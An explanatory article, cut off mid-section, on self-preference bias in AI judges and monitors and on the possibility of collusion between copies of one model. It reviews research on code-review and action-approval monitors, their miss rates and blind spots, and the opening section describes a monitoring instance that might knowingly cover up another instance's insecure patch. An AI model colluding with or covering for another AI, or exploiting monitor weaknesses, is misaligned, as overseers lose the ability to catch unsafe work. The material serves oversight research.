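# Benign self-preference and strategic collusion in AI monitors

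## AI models that judge and monitor other AI models

Software companies now use language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, both to write code and to check it. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) for a function that reads n whole numbers and returns them as a list. The agent writes a patch, or proposed code change, that reserves four bytes of memory for each number without checking how large n is. In 32-bit arithmetic that is a serious mistake. If n is 1,073,741,825, four times n wraps round to 4, so the program reserves room for a single number and then writes far past the end of that memory. An attacker who can choose n can crash the program and may be able to do worse. A second copy of the same model reviews the patch and approves it.

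The second copy may have approved the patch by mistake, because something about the patch, or about the way the conversation presented it, made the code look safer to the model than it was. Or it may have noticed the missing check and covered it up to serve an aim it shared with the copy that wrote the patch. Researchers call a model's bias towards its own work self-preference, and they call the cover-up collusion.

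The bias is called "benign" because nobody intended it and the model isn't pursuing a goal through it. Its effects can still be as bad as those of a cover-up, because in both cases the memory bug reaches users and an attacker can exploit it.

### What judges and monitors do

A judge is a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two. A monitor is a language model that reviews the actions of another model, called the monitored model, and decides whether to pass or flag them.

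Developers need judges mostly where no answer key exists. When a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, calls for essays or advice, somebody has to grade the results, and a judge can grade thousands of them cheaply. Developers also use judges during training. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt a task many times and adjusts it towards the attempts that earned the most reward, so the next model will do more of whatever the judge overrates. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, allows the automated checks used in training its coding models to be over-sensitive, because it would rather catch every mistake there than avoid false complaints.

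Code review is a typical job for a monitor. At OpenAI, a model reviews every pull request (a proposed change to a program's code), and by October 2025 the same system handled more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

Other monitors review actions before they are carried out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running most commands. In auto mode, a second model decides instead, and in August 2026 Anthropic made this the default on several of its plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that users were approving 97% of the prompts, many of them apparently by reflex. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap may well be narrower in real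 use, because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers were not working on code they cared about. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, in which the monitor reviewed 720 and denied seven.

Monitors also review logs after the fact when there is too much text for people to read. When the research organisation METR investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the company Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) quote a warning from METR that the model reading the transcripts would often uncritically adopt the perspective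 of the agent it was reviewing.

### The same model on both sides

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterward. Each running copy of the model is an instance. A company can run thousands of instances from the same weights, but they share no memory. An instance works from the text it is given, so it has access to what another instance wrote only if someone passes that text along. The reviewing instance in the opening case therefore doesn't remember writing the patch, but it has all the same habits and gaps from training as the instance that wrote it.

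Some systems already use the same model to do the work and to monitor it. Trębacz and colleagues describe OpenAI's code writer and code monitor as "the same underlying model with different tasks". OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the monitor that approves actions as "itself a Codex agent" with a narrower job; it reads a compact transcript and the requested action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. At Anthropic, the two models may differ. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the monitor runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, whatever model the user has picked for the work, but a session on the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 also uses Sonnet 4.6 as its monitor. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) reproduces a published method, ACCORD, in which a monitor approves or rejects an agent's code before it runs. ACCORD's specification uses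 the same model in both roles.

Developers have ordinary reasons for doing this. One is capability, since a company's strongest model at writing code is often also its best at finding faults in code. In the tests behind Codex's action monitor, Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both detecting risk and working out what the user wanted. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, note that asking the agent for a review as a follow-up question saves computation, because the processing already done on the conversation can be reused, and leaves the developer less to build. Sometimes the reason is convenience. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) is designed on the assumption that a non-expert who generates code with a language model will probably review it with one too.

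The follow-up question turns out to be a bad bargain. Khullar and colleagues took real software issues, planted comments in the code that steered models into writing insecure patches, kept the patches where this worked, and asked each model whether to approve what it had written. In one setting the model was five times as likely to approve when the question came in the same conversation as when the patch arrived in a new one. A separate instance meets the patch in a new conversation, so the second copy in the opening case escapes this particular effect. (Any favouritism that acts in both set-ups would not show up in the comparison.)

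### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Many monitors give a score rather than a yes or no, and flag everything at or above a threshold the developer picks. Anthropic had a model grade past sessions on a harm scale from 0 to 10, where 0 meant a reversible slip in the user's own workspace, 7 meant damage like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Suppose a monitor uses a similar scale and flags at 6. If something lowers its scores by two points, it will pass the database deletion, which now scores 5 instead of 7, but still flag an action whose score drops from 9 to 7.

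So a modest shift doesn't change the verdict on actions at the top of the scale, but it lets through dangerous actions that score just above the threshold. The effect depends on how many actions score in that range. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that out of 100 dangerous actions, 10 score below 6 even without the shift, 40 score 6 or 7, and 50 score 8 or more. The shift raises the number that get through from 10 to 50, so the miss rate, which is the share of unsafe or wrong items that a monitor passes, rises from 10% to 50%. Each of those passes is a lenient verdict, a term that also covers a judge's over-generous score.

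A developer who knew about the shift could undo its effect by lowering the threshold to 4. But she would have to test the monitor under the conditions in which the shift occurs, and Khullar and colleagues found that tests on fixed examples from other authors often don't reveal it. Lowering the threshold also fully works only if ratings shift by the same amount for good and bad work. In their test of code correctness, ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones. When the model wrote and rated the patch in one response, the probability that a working patch outscored a broken one fell from 0.99 to 0.89, a loss that changing the threshold can't recover.

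The opposite error is a false alarm, a flag on something harmless, and developers usually have to accept more false alarms to get fewer misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both rates for an earlier version of its monitor. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones, in a set of only 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Adding a second stage that checked the flagged actions more carefully cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic shipped the two-stage version. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, Hall and Thompson's best monitors caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on a test and about 80% of cases of agents hiding what they could do. At that rate, 10,000 harmless transcripts would produce 500 false alarms for somebody to read.

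OpenAI made the same kind of choice for code review, on the ground that programmers bypass a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues want the monitor to raise a possible bug only when the expected benefit outweighs the expected cost:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} > C_{\text{verification}} + P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Under this rule, a monitor reports a finding only when the chance that it is right, times the benefit of reporting it, exceeds the time someone spends checking it plus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. The monitor will therefore stay silent about some real bugs because it isn't confident enough in them, so some lenient verdicts result only from how the developer set the monitor up.

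### Inability and shared blind spots

Alternatively, the second copy in the opening case may have given its approval simply because it could not detect the bug.

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, found this bug in code from all seven models they tested, and they suspect the models learned it from their training data, since most C code on the internet leaves out the check. They also took 89 pieces of code that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable, written by an earlier set of five models, and asked the model that wrote each one to review it for security. The models missed the vulnerability in 19 of the 89, or 21%. Mistral Large missed none of its 17, and GPT-4o missed 6 of its 18. These results call for caution because Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose tool found the bugs, and all five models are now old. The set also contained no safe code, so a model that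 called everything vulnerable would have scored perfectly.

The 70 catches show that a model can recognise a bug it wrote when someone asks it to look, so a monitor may catch mistakes made by a model with the same weights. The 19 misses are harder to interpret because Blain and Noiseux did not give the same code to another model of equal skill. Without that comparison, the misses could come from ignorance or from favouritism.

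OpenAI's data are similarly ambiguous. Trębacz and colleagues found that the Codex monitor consistently caught a larger share of known bugs in human-written code than in code written by Codex. Favouritism could explain this, but so could a difference in how hard the two kinds of code are to check, which is the explanation they suggest.

A shared blind spot is a special case of inability in which the monitor misses a fault for the same reason that the author made it. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for handing code review over to AI agents, acknowledges this risk when one model family both writes and reviews the code. Its main remedy for missed faults in general is to require agreement among a panel of independent agents, potentially on different models, before any code is accepted.

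Independent judges are hard to find, though. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared the errors of ten judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. At that correlation, ten judges are worth only about 3.5 independent ones, by the standard formula for n equally correlated measurements, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), which gives 10 / 2.89. This matches the figure they report. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a related trend, in which more capable models make more similar mistakes even after an adjustment for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. A monitor from a rival company, with no tie to the opening patch's author, might well have approved the patch too.

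A monitor can also pass a dangerous action because it misjudges what the user has permitted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its monitor had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the monitor shared an aim with the agent, even though letting through an action it recognised as risky can look like a cover-up.

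Attributing a lenient verdict to bias requires some sign that the model would have caught the same fault in another author's work, or in the same work presented differently. A claim of collusion needs evidence that the monitor recognised the fault, understood that it should be flagged, and let it pass anyway to further a shared aim.

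## What self-preference is and how it is measured

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over others'. In the usual test, a judge sees two unlabelled answers to the same question, one of its own and one from another model, and picks the better one.

A model that prefers its own answer may be right to do so. Suppose a model solves an equation correctly, another model gets it wrong, and the first model, acting as judge, prefers its own solution. This is legitimate self-preference, because any competent judge would have reached the same verdict. Harmful self-preference means choosing one's own answer when it is wrong and the other answer is right. The distinction only covers comparisons in which exactly one answer is right, since otherwise there is no correct winner to pick. With essays or advice, somebody has to decide first which answer deserves to win.

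### Why a raw win rate misleads

The simplest measure of self-preference is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, show how misleading it can be. They had eight recent models answer 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to an online service. The same models then ranked all the answers, which were shuffled and had the models' names hidden. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a rival's 99.4% of the time, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so 18.8% of the time. The other judges also thought that Opus 5 wrote the best answers and this Qwen model the worst, so these rates are not evidence by themselves that Opus 5 is hugely biased towards itself or that the Qwen model is biased against itself.

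So Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that same answer:

$$\text{bias} = \text{average rank from the other judges} - \text{rank from its own judge}$$

The measure compares where a judge ranks its own answer with where the other judges rank that same answer, so the answer's quality cancels out. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places in a list of eight.

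| Judge | Own answer ranked above a rival's | Average rank from all eight judges | Bias, in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.89 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 3.37 | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 4.30 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 3.92 | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 4.39 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.62 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 6.52 | 0.73 |
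| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.99 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most striking case, since the panel as a whole ranked its answers in the middle of the list and Sol ranked them near the top. Opus 5's moderate figure is close to the highest it could get, because the other judges already ranked its answers about second on average. Opus 5 could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by nearly that much. The measure therefore can't fairly compare a judge that writes excellent answers with one that writes average answers.

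Scores can be as misleading as win rates when used to measure self-preference. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but it marked other models' answers down even further. As a result, it ranked its own answers more than two places higher than the other judges did.

Measuring a judge against other judges has a weakness, because a judge can disagree with the others and still be right. A judge with unusual but sound views about medicine would write answers that fit those views and then rank them highly. Ansari and colleagues had not finished the physician review that might have settled who was right.

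### Tests with a known right answer

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using tasks that a computer can mark: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions of fact (MMLU) and short programming exercises marked by running the code (MBPP+).

Chen and colleagues tested eleven judges from three families, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2, ranging in size from 3 to 72 billion weights. These are all old models now. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from a Llama model with one billion weights to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some earlier studies had matched different judges against different rivals, which made it hard to tell whether one judge was more biased than another or had just faced weaker rivals. Because judges are sensitive to the order of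 the answers, the researchers ran every comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts named different winners.

The models that solved more problems picked their own answers more often, and those answers were usually correct. In comparisons where exactly one answer was right, the largest Qwen model was correct 96.57% of the time when it picked its own answer on MATH500, and the best Llama model was correct 95.16% of the time. On the other two sets of tasks, these models were correct in 81% to 89% of such cases.

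When the largest Qwen model was wrong and its rival was right, it still picked its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. Larger models generally made this mistake more often than smaller ones, although the trend was weaker for programming.

A judge can be right in 96% of its self-picks and still choose its own answer in 86% of the cases where that answer is wrong. For example, in 1,000 hypothetical comparisons with exactly one right answer each, the judge's own answer is right in 950 and wrong in 50. The judge picks itself in 930 of the 950 and in 43 of the 50 (86%), so 930 of its 973 self-picks (95.6%) are legitimate.

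A judge that always picked itself without reading the answers would be right in 950 of 1,000 self-picks, or 95%. A high share of legitimate self-picks therefore shows that a model usually solves the problems correctly, but it is little evidence of whether the model judges fairly. The same caution applies to another of the paper's main results, that better problem-solvers are also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three sets of tasks. Some correlation would appear even if every judge picked itself without reading the answers, because models that solve more problems would be right more often.

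Harmful self-preference is the more informative measure, since a judge that always chose its own answer would score 100% on it. It can only occur on problems that the judge got wrong, so strong models have fewer chances to show it. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that people focus their own checking on the kinds of task where a judge is known to be weak.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether judges do better when they reason before giving a verdict. In the main experiment, the judges only output a choice. When asked to work through the comparison step by step first, they showed less harmful self-preference on both MATH500 and MMLU. It fell further with five models that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained to produce long chains of reasoning. Those five share an underlying model with some of the original judges but have had extra training, so they differ from those judges in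 more than the length of their reasoning.

### Comparing with another model's wrong answer

A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, so a judge that picks its own wrong answer 86% of the time may not be favouring itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compares such a model to a student who couldn't answer an exam question unaided. The student will often do badly on a multiple-choice version too, and will guess or choose whatever sounds convincing.

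Their remedy, the Evaluator Quality Baseline, is to find out how often the judge falls for a wrong answer that it didn't write. They start with a question on which the judge's own answer lost to a better answer from a rival, and then look for a third model whose answer also lost to that same rival answer. The judge compares its own losing answer with the rival's, and then the third model's losing answer with the rival's. For each comparison, Roytburg and colleagues read off the probability that the judge assigns to the wrong choice, averaged over both orders. The difference is the self-preference:

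$$P(\text{picks its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{picks another model's wrong answer})$$

In an invented case, a judge picks its own wrong answer 60% of the time. Given another model's wrong answer to the same questions, it picks that 55% of the time. Only 5 points are self-preference. The other 55 are poor judgement, which earlier measures would have counted as bias. (Blain and Noiseux's code-review test lacked this comparison.)

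Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier sets of experiments in this way, including those of Chen and colleagues, with 37,448 evaluation pairs in all. Only 51% of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference came from the judge's readiness to pick a wrong answer to that question regardless of who wrote it, and the other 10.4% was a preference for its own. The plain-language summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* on the conference's website describes the bias as absent in 89.6% of reported instances, which is a stronger claim and doesn't fit with about half the findings staying significant.

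The remainder varies widely. Only two of the eleven judges still showed a significant preference for their own wrong answers on MATH500, compared with seven on MMLU. The largest Qwen model had an excess of 20 points on MATH500 (from just 20 examples) and 19.3 points on MMLU. Within the Qwen family, the excess on MMLU rises steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the model with 3 billion weights to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3. So the pattern Chen and colleagues reported, in which larger models favour themselves more when they are wrong, still holds after the correction, at least in this family.

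Some results went the other way. In a rerun of the 2024 news-summary experiments of Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, GPT-4 was about 23 points less likely to pick its own inferior summary than another model's. This doesn't necessarily mean GPT-4 is biased against itself. Roytburg and colleagues match the two losing answers only on both having lost, so one may still be much better than the other, and the models substituted for GPT-4 included newer ones. For summaries and other open-ended tasks, a language model also had to decide which answer was worse. On the three tasks with a definite answer, stricter matching didn't change the overall result but reversed the sign of the effect for a few judges.

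The benefit of reasoning also became less clear. With the baseline applied, step-by-step reasoning cut the excess for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU from 23.3 points to 9.7. For Qwen2.5 14B on MATH500, the excess rose from slightly below zero to 18.4, although the second figure comes from many more examples than the first. Roytburg and colleagues didn't retest the long-reasoning models, which had shown the largest improvement, so that part of the earlier finding has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

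The original 60% error rate in the invented case still matters, because someone relying on that judge gets the wrong verdict 60% of the time. But the baseline changes the remedy. Having the judge assess only other models' work would reduce the error rate to 55%, and any further improvement would have to come from a more capable judge.

### Answers of equal quality

A third approach uses pairs of answers that are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, gave 100 everyday requests to 20 models and had two others, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every answer from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers scored 9.25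 and 9.375.

Yang and colleagues had each judge compare its own answer with an equally good one, so that quality gave it no reason to prefer its own. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and a self-pick counted only if it chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they measured how often the judge chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of 22.9 points towards other models' answers.

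Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to zero. To check whether the models could judge quality at all, Yang and colleagues also gave each one 100 pairs of answers with a large difference in quality. Seven models fell short of the pass mark, which was picking the better answer at least 80% of the time. Two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, scored little better than chance, but both are strong reasoning models, so their low scores may be due to the test, which required a one-letter verdict. Among the 13 that passed, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8, and three fell in between.

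Yang and colleagues' data offer only limited support for the claim in their introduction that stronger models often have a larger bias. Across all 20 models, the quality of a model's answers did not correlate significantly with its self-preference. Several strong models, including LongCat and DeepSeek-V3.2, favoured themselves heavily, but an earlier DeepSeek-V3 combined high quality with almost no bias. The results do show that a model can be good at telling strong answers from weak ones and still favour its own.

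The answers treated as equal in quality may not have been equal. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave scores more than 0.25 apart to over half of the individual answers, so their scores may be too imprecise to support distinctions as small as 0.25. The automatic labels did agree fairly well with human judgment. Three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, and their groupings matched the labels for 79.8% of pairs, in a sample chosen to be difficult.

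Yang and colleagues' measure also includes any liking for a style that the judge happens to use itself, because subtracting the baseline doesn't remove it. For example, a judge that likes bullet points and writes a lot of them will tend to pick its own answers. In the baseline pairs, the designated answer is equally likely to be the one with bullet points or the one without, so the effect of the judge's taste averages out and isn't subtracted.

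They also tried to reduce the bias by having four high-bias models pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The majority of these five picks decided the verdict. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, and by 69.9% for LongCat. Asking the judges to reason first worked less reliably and sometimes made the bias slightly worse, consistent with the mixed results of Roytburg and colleagues.

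### Whether the findings conflict

These three studies mostly measure different things, so their findings conflict less than they can appear to. One found self-preference mostly legitimate, another found most of it spurious, and the third found large biases in both directions. Chen and colleagues measure how often a judge wrongly picks its own answer, whatever the reason. Roytburg and colleagues measure how much of that error is specific to the judge's own answers. Yang and colleagues test what a judge does when neither answer deserves to win, so their test contains no harmful self-preference in the strict sense. A model could break ties in its own favour and still choose the other answer whenever its own was clearly worse.

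Two studies appear to disagree about Llama 3.1 8B, which both tested on requests from AlpacaEval, a standard collection. Roytburg and colleagues found that it favoured itself by 6.8 points, while Yang and colleagues found that it favoured others by 6.0. But in Yang and colleagues' test, it picked its own answer in both orders only 2% of the time, against a baseline of 8%. Its choices seem to have depended mostly on which answer came first, and it was one of the seven models that failed the competence check, so the sign of its bias matters little.

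It is less clear whether self-preference increases with model strength. Roytburg and colleagues found that the bias grows with model size within the Qwen2.5 family, but Yang and colleagues found no overall trend among models from many companies. Both findings may be right, since models in the same family are trained more similarly than models from different companies. The bias also varies by task. After the baseline correction, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points on MMLU but slightly disfavoured them on MATH500. In the equal-quality test, it favoured other models by 15.1 points.

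A more direct challenge comes from Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They removed writing style from the test altogether. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then scored the selections without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score, and Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points on a seven-point scale. Nearly every other judge rated Kimi's selections among the best too. Once Chae and colleagues had allowed for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and had left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average advantage shrank to 0.003 points. (Telling a judge that a selection was its own did raise the score, but that is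 self-attribution bias, a separate effect.)

Ansari and colleagues also hid the authors' names and held quality fixed, and all eight of their judges favoured themselves. The most obvious difference is that their judges read full written answers, while those of Chae and colleagues saw only lists of sentences that no judge had written. That difference could matter if judges respond to their own way of writing, although the models and statistical methods differed too. The size of the bias also depended on the material. When the same eight models ranked simulated consultations with patients instead of single answers, their average bias fell from 1.22 places to about 0.6.

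Self-preference is real, but it is smaller than the first win rates suggested, and some capable judges favour other models' outputs over their own. A result for one judge on one kind of task can't be assumed to hold for other judges or tasks. To find out whether a particular monitor favours its own code, a developer would have to test it on the kind of code it will review, comparing how it rates its own code and equally faulty code from other models.

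## Why a model favours its own work without intending to

Researchers have proposed four mechanisms that could lead a model to favour its own work even if it has no goals. The model may recognise its own text and rate it higher for that reason. It may favour any text that resembles what it would have written. It may still hold the mistaken belief that led it to a wrong answer. Or it may stand by an action because the conversation presents that action as something it has already done. These mechanisms can overlap, and few experiments have isolated one of them.

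### Recognition

By 2024, several teams had noticed that judges tended to pick their own answers, but it was unclear whether this was because of authorship or because the judges favoured the style they wrote in. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tests whether models prefer their own texts because they recognise them.

In one study, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles that had human-written summaries, 1,000 from each of two collections. Each model then saw pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and was asked separately which was better and which it had written. The second question measures self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own outputs from others'. GPT-4 answered it correctly 73.5% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from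 those of the two stronger models.

A model may recognise its own summaries but prefer them for some other reason. So Panickssery and colleagues changed how well models could recognise their own work and checked whether the preference changed too. They did this by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on a small set of examples. Each example showed a model two summaries of the same article and trained it to answer with the number of the one it had written. The researchers used half of the articles in a collection for training and the other half for testing. Afterwards, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Across all the versions the researchers had trained, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was close to linear. This held even when the training and test articles came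 from different collections.

Fine-tuning in itself doesn't seem to have caused the bias. Panickssery and colleagues trained other versions of the models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and some to answer "1" every time or at random. These versions showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. Higher quality doesn't seem to explain how the models recognised their own summaries either. Fine-tuning improved their recognition, but evaluators slightly preferred the summaries that the models had written before it.

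Panickssery and colleagues wrote that the correlation doesn't by itself prove that recognition causes self-preference, and that the tools needed to prove it by inspecting a model's inner workings didn't yet exist. Their controls also don't rule out at least one other explanation. The fine-tuned models had been shown pairs of numbered summaries and had learned to answer with the number of their own. The question about quality also showed two numbered summaries and asked for a "1" or a "2", so the models may partly have still been answering the question they were trained on. The control of training other models to count vowels wouldn't reveal this, because counting vowels doesn't teach a model to pick its own summary.

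In an experiment that involved no training, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the rival summary that now carried their own name. The swap made no clear difference for these two models on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either collection.

Roytburg and colleagues later reran the summary experiments with their own baseline and found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were both less likely to pick their own inferior summaries than another model's, by about 20 points. This weakens part of the case, because it casts doubt on whether these judges unfairly favoured themselves to begin with. However, they reported results only for ordinary GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the rerun doesn't settle what happened in the fine-tuned models.

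Roytburg and colleagues also measured how undecided each judge was, meaning how evenly it split its probability between the two choices. On questions the judge had got wrong, it was about as undecided over another model's losing answer as over its own (correlation 0.85). If the judge favoured its own answer because it recognised it, one might expect it to be less undecided there.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more support to the idea that judges favour their own work because they recognise it. In this study, judges check an answer against a list of specific requirements. The researchers asked nine judges which outputs they had written, then split each judge's own outputs into those it recognised and those it didn't. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, self-preference reached 1.88 for the recognised outputs, where 1 means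 no bias, and was lower for the rest. This is still a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since a judge that is unsure who wrote a program might claim it because it thinks the program is good.

### Familiarity

The second mechanism doesn't require the judge to know who wrote anything. A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the same probabilities can show how predictable the model finds a text that someone else wrote. The usual measure is perplexity:

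$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, given the tokens before it. The perplexity is 2 if the model gave every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gave every token a probability of one tenth. Low perplexity therefore means the text is familiar to the model. A model's own outputs usually have low perplexity because it tends to choose tokens it considers likely.

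Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that self-preference is mostly a preference for low perplexity. They first measured the bias of eight judges by comparing their verdicts with the human votes in Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared responses from two models. GPT-4 had the largest bias. It agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases (94%) where they preferred its own response, but in only 118 of the 278 cases (42%) where they preferred the other model's. Wataoka and colleagues took the difference, 0.52, as GPT-4's self-preference. Some of that difference is probably ordinary misjudgement, but they had no baseline for subtracting it.

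For six older open models, they then calculated the perplexity of both responses in each pair and sorted the pairs by the difference. At each level of difference, they compared how often the judge picked the first response with how often people did. This comparison was needed because predictable text may simply be better, in which case people should prefer it too. Four of the six judges responded to perplexity more strongly than people did.

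Next, Wataoka and colleagues separated the pairs that contained the judge's own response from those that didn't. Given the same gap in perplexity, four of the six judges were about as likely to pick another model's response as their own. The researchers concluded that judges favour their own outputs because those outputs are familiar, and would favour another model's output as much if it were equally familiar. The other two judges, Dolly and StableLM, had shown little or no self-preference to begin with.

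The main weakness is that Wataoka and colleagues never tested the explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because they couldn't obtain its perplexity values. They found the same sensitivity to perplexity in newer Llama models, but Chatbot Arena contained no human votes on those models' responses, so they couldn't determine whether perplexity accounts for any preference the models have for their own work.

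Examples from Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have favoured its own responses for another reason. Asked to list some blue items, GPT-4 first said that it was a language model and couldn't see the objects around the user, then gave a list. GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own response. The researchers suggest that an advanced model may reward responses that follow its own policies about how to answer. That is closer to agreeing with a response than to finding its wording familiar.

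*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation* tested the explanation more directly, using only the quarter of outputs that each judge found most familiar. If familiarity fully explained the bias, the bias should disappear there. It was still 1.48 on the programming tasks, but 1.03, close to no bias, on HealthBench, a set of health questions. A judge's own outputs might still be the most familiar ones within that quarter, but 1.48 seems too large to attribute to the remaining differences in familiarity.

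Chae and colleagues raise a different objection, based on their test with story ingredients. Each model had a distinctive pattern of choices, so a judge should have found its own selections the most familiar and scored them higher. After the statistical corrections, judges did not score their own selections higher. This counts against the familiarity explanation only if choosing ready-made sentences makes them familiar in the relevant sense. It may not, because a sentence's perplexity depends largely on its wording, and no judge had written these sentences.

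#### Favouring a model trained on related data

If familiarity matters, a judge should also favour other models that have learned its style. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on a larger model's answers, and the student learns some of the larger model's style along with the content. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested in *Preference Leakage* whether the larger model then favours its student.

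In one study, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Each set of answers was used to train two student models, a small Mistral model and a Qwen model, and the three large models then judged the students against each other. The study's score measures how far a judge rates its own student above the average of two judges' ratings of that student. For example, if GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's figure is a fifth higher than the average, so its excess is 20%. The score for a pair of judges is the average of their two excesses.

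With the Mistral students, the GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 23.6%, and the Llama and Gemini pair scored 16.4%. Both pairs scored somewhat higher with the Qwen students. The GPT-4o and Llama pair scored near zero, at −0.1% with the Mistral students and 1.7% with the Qwen students. The score only measures disagreement between two judges, so it would also be near zero if GPT-4o and Llama had the same tastes and both unfairly favoured the same student.

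Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that had written the training answers, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Writer of the student's training answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, given the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, given different prompts | 22.3% |
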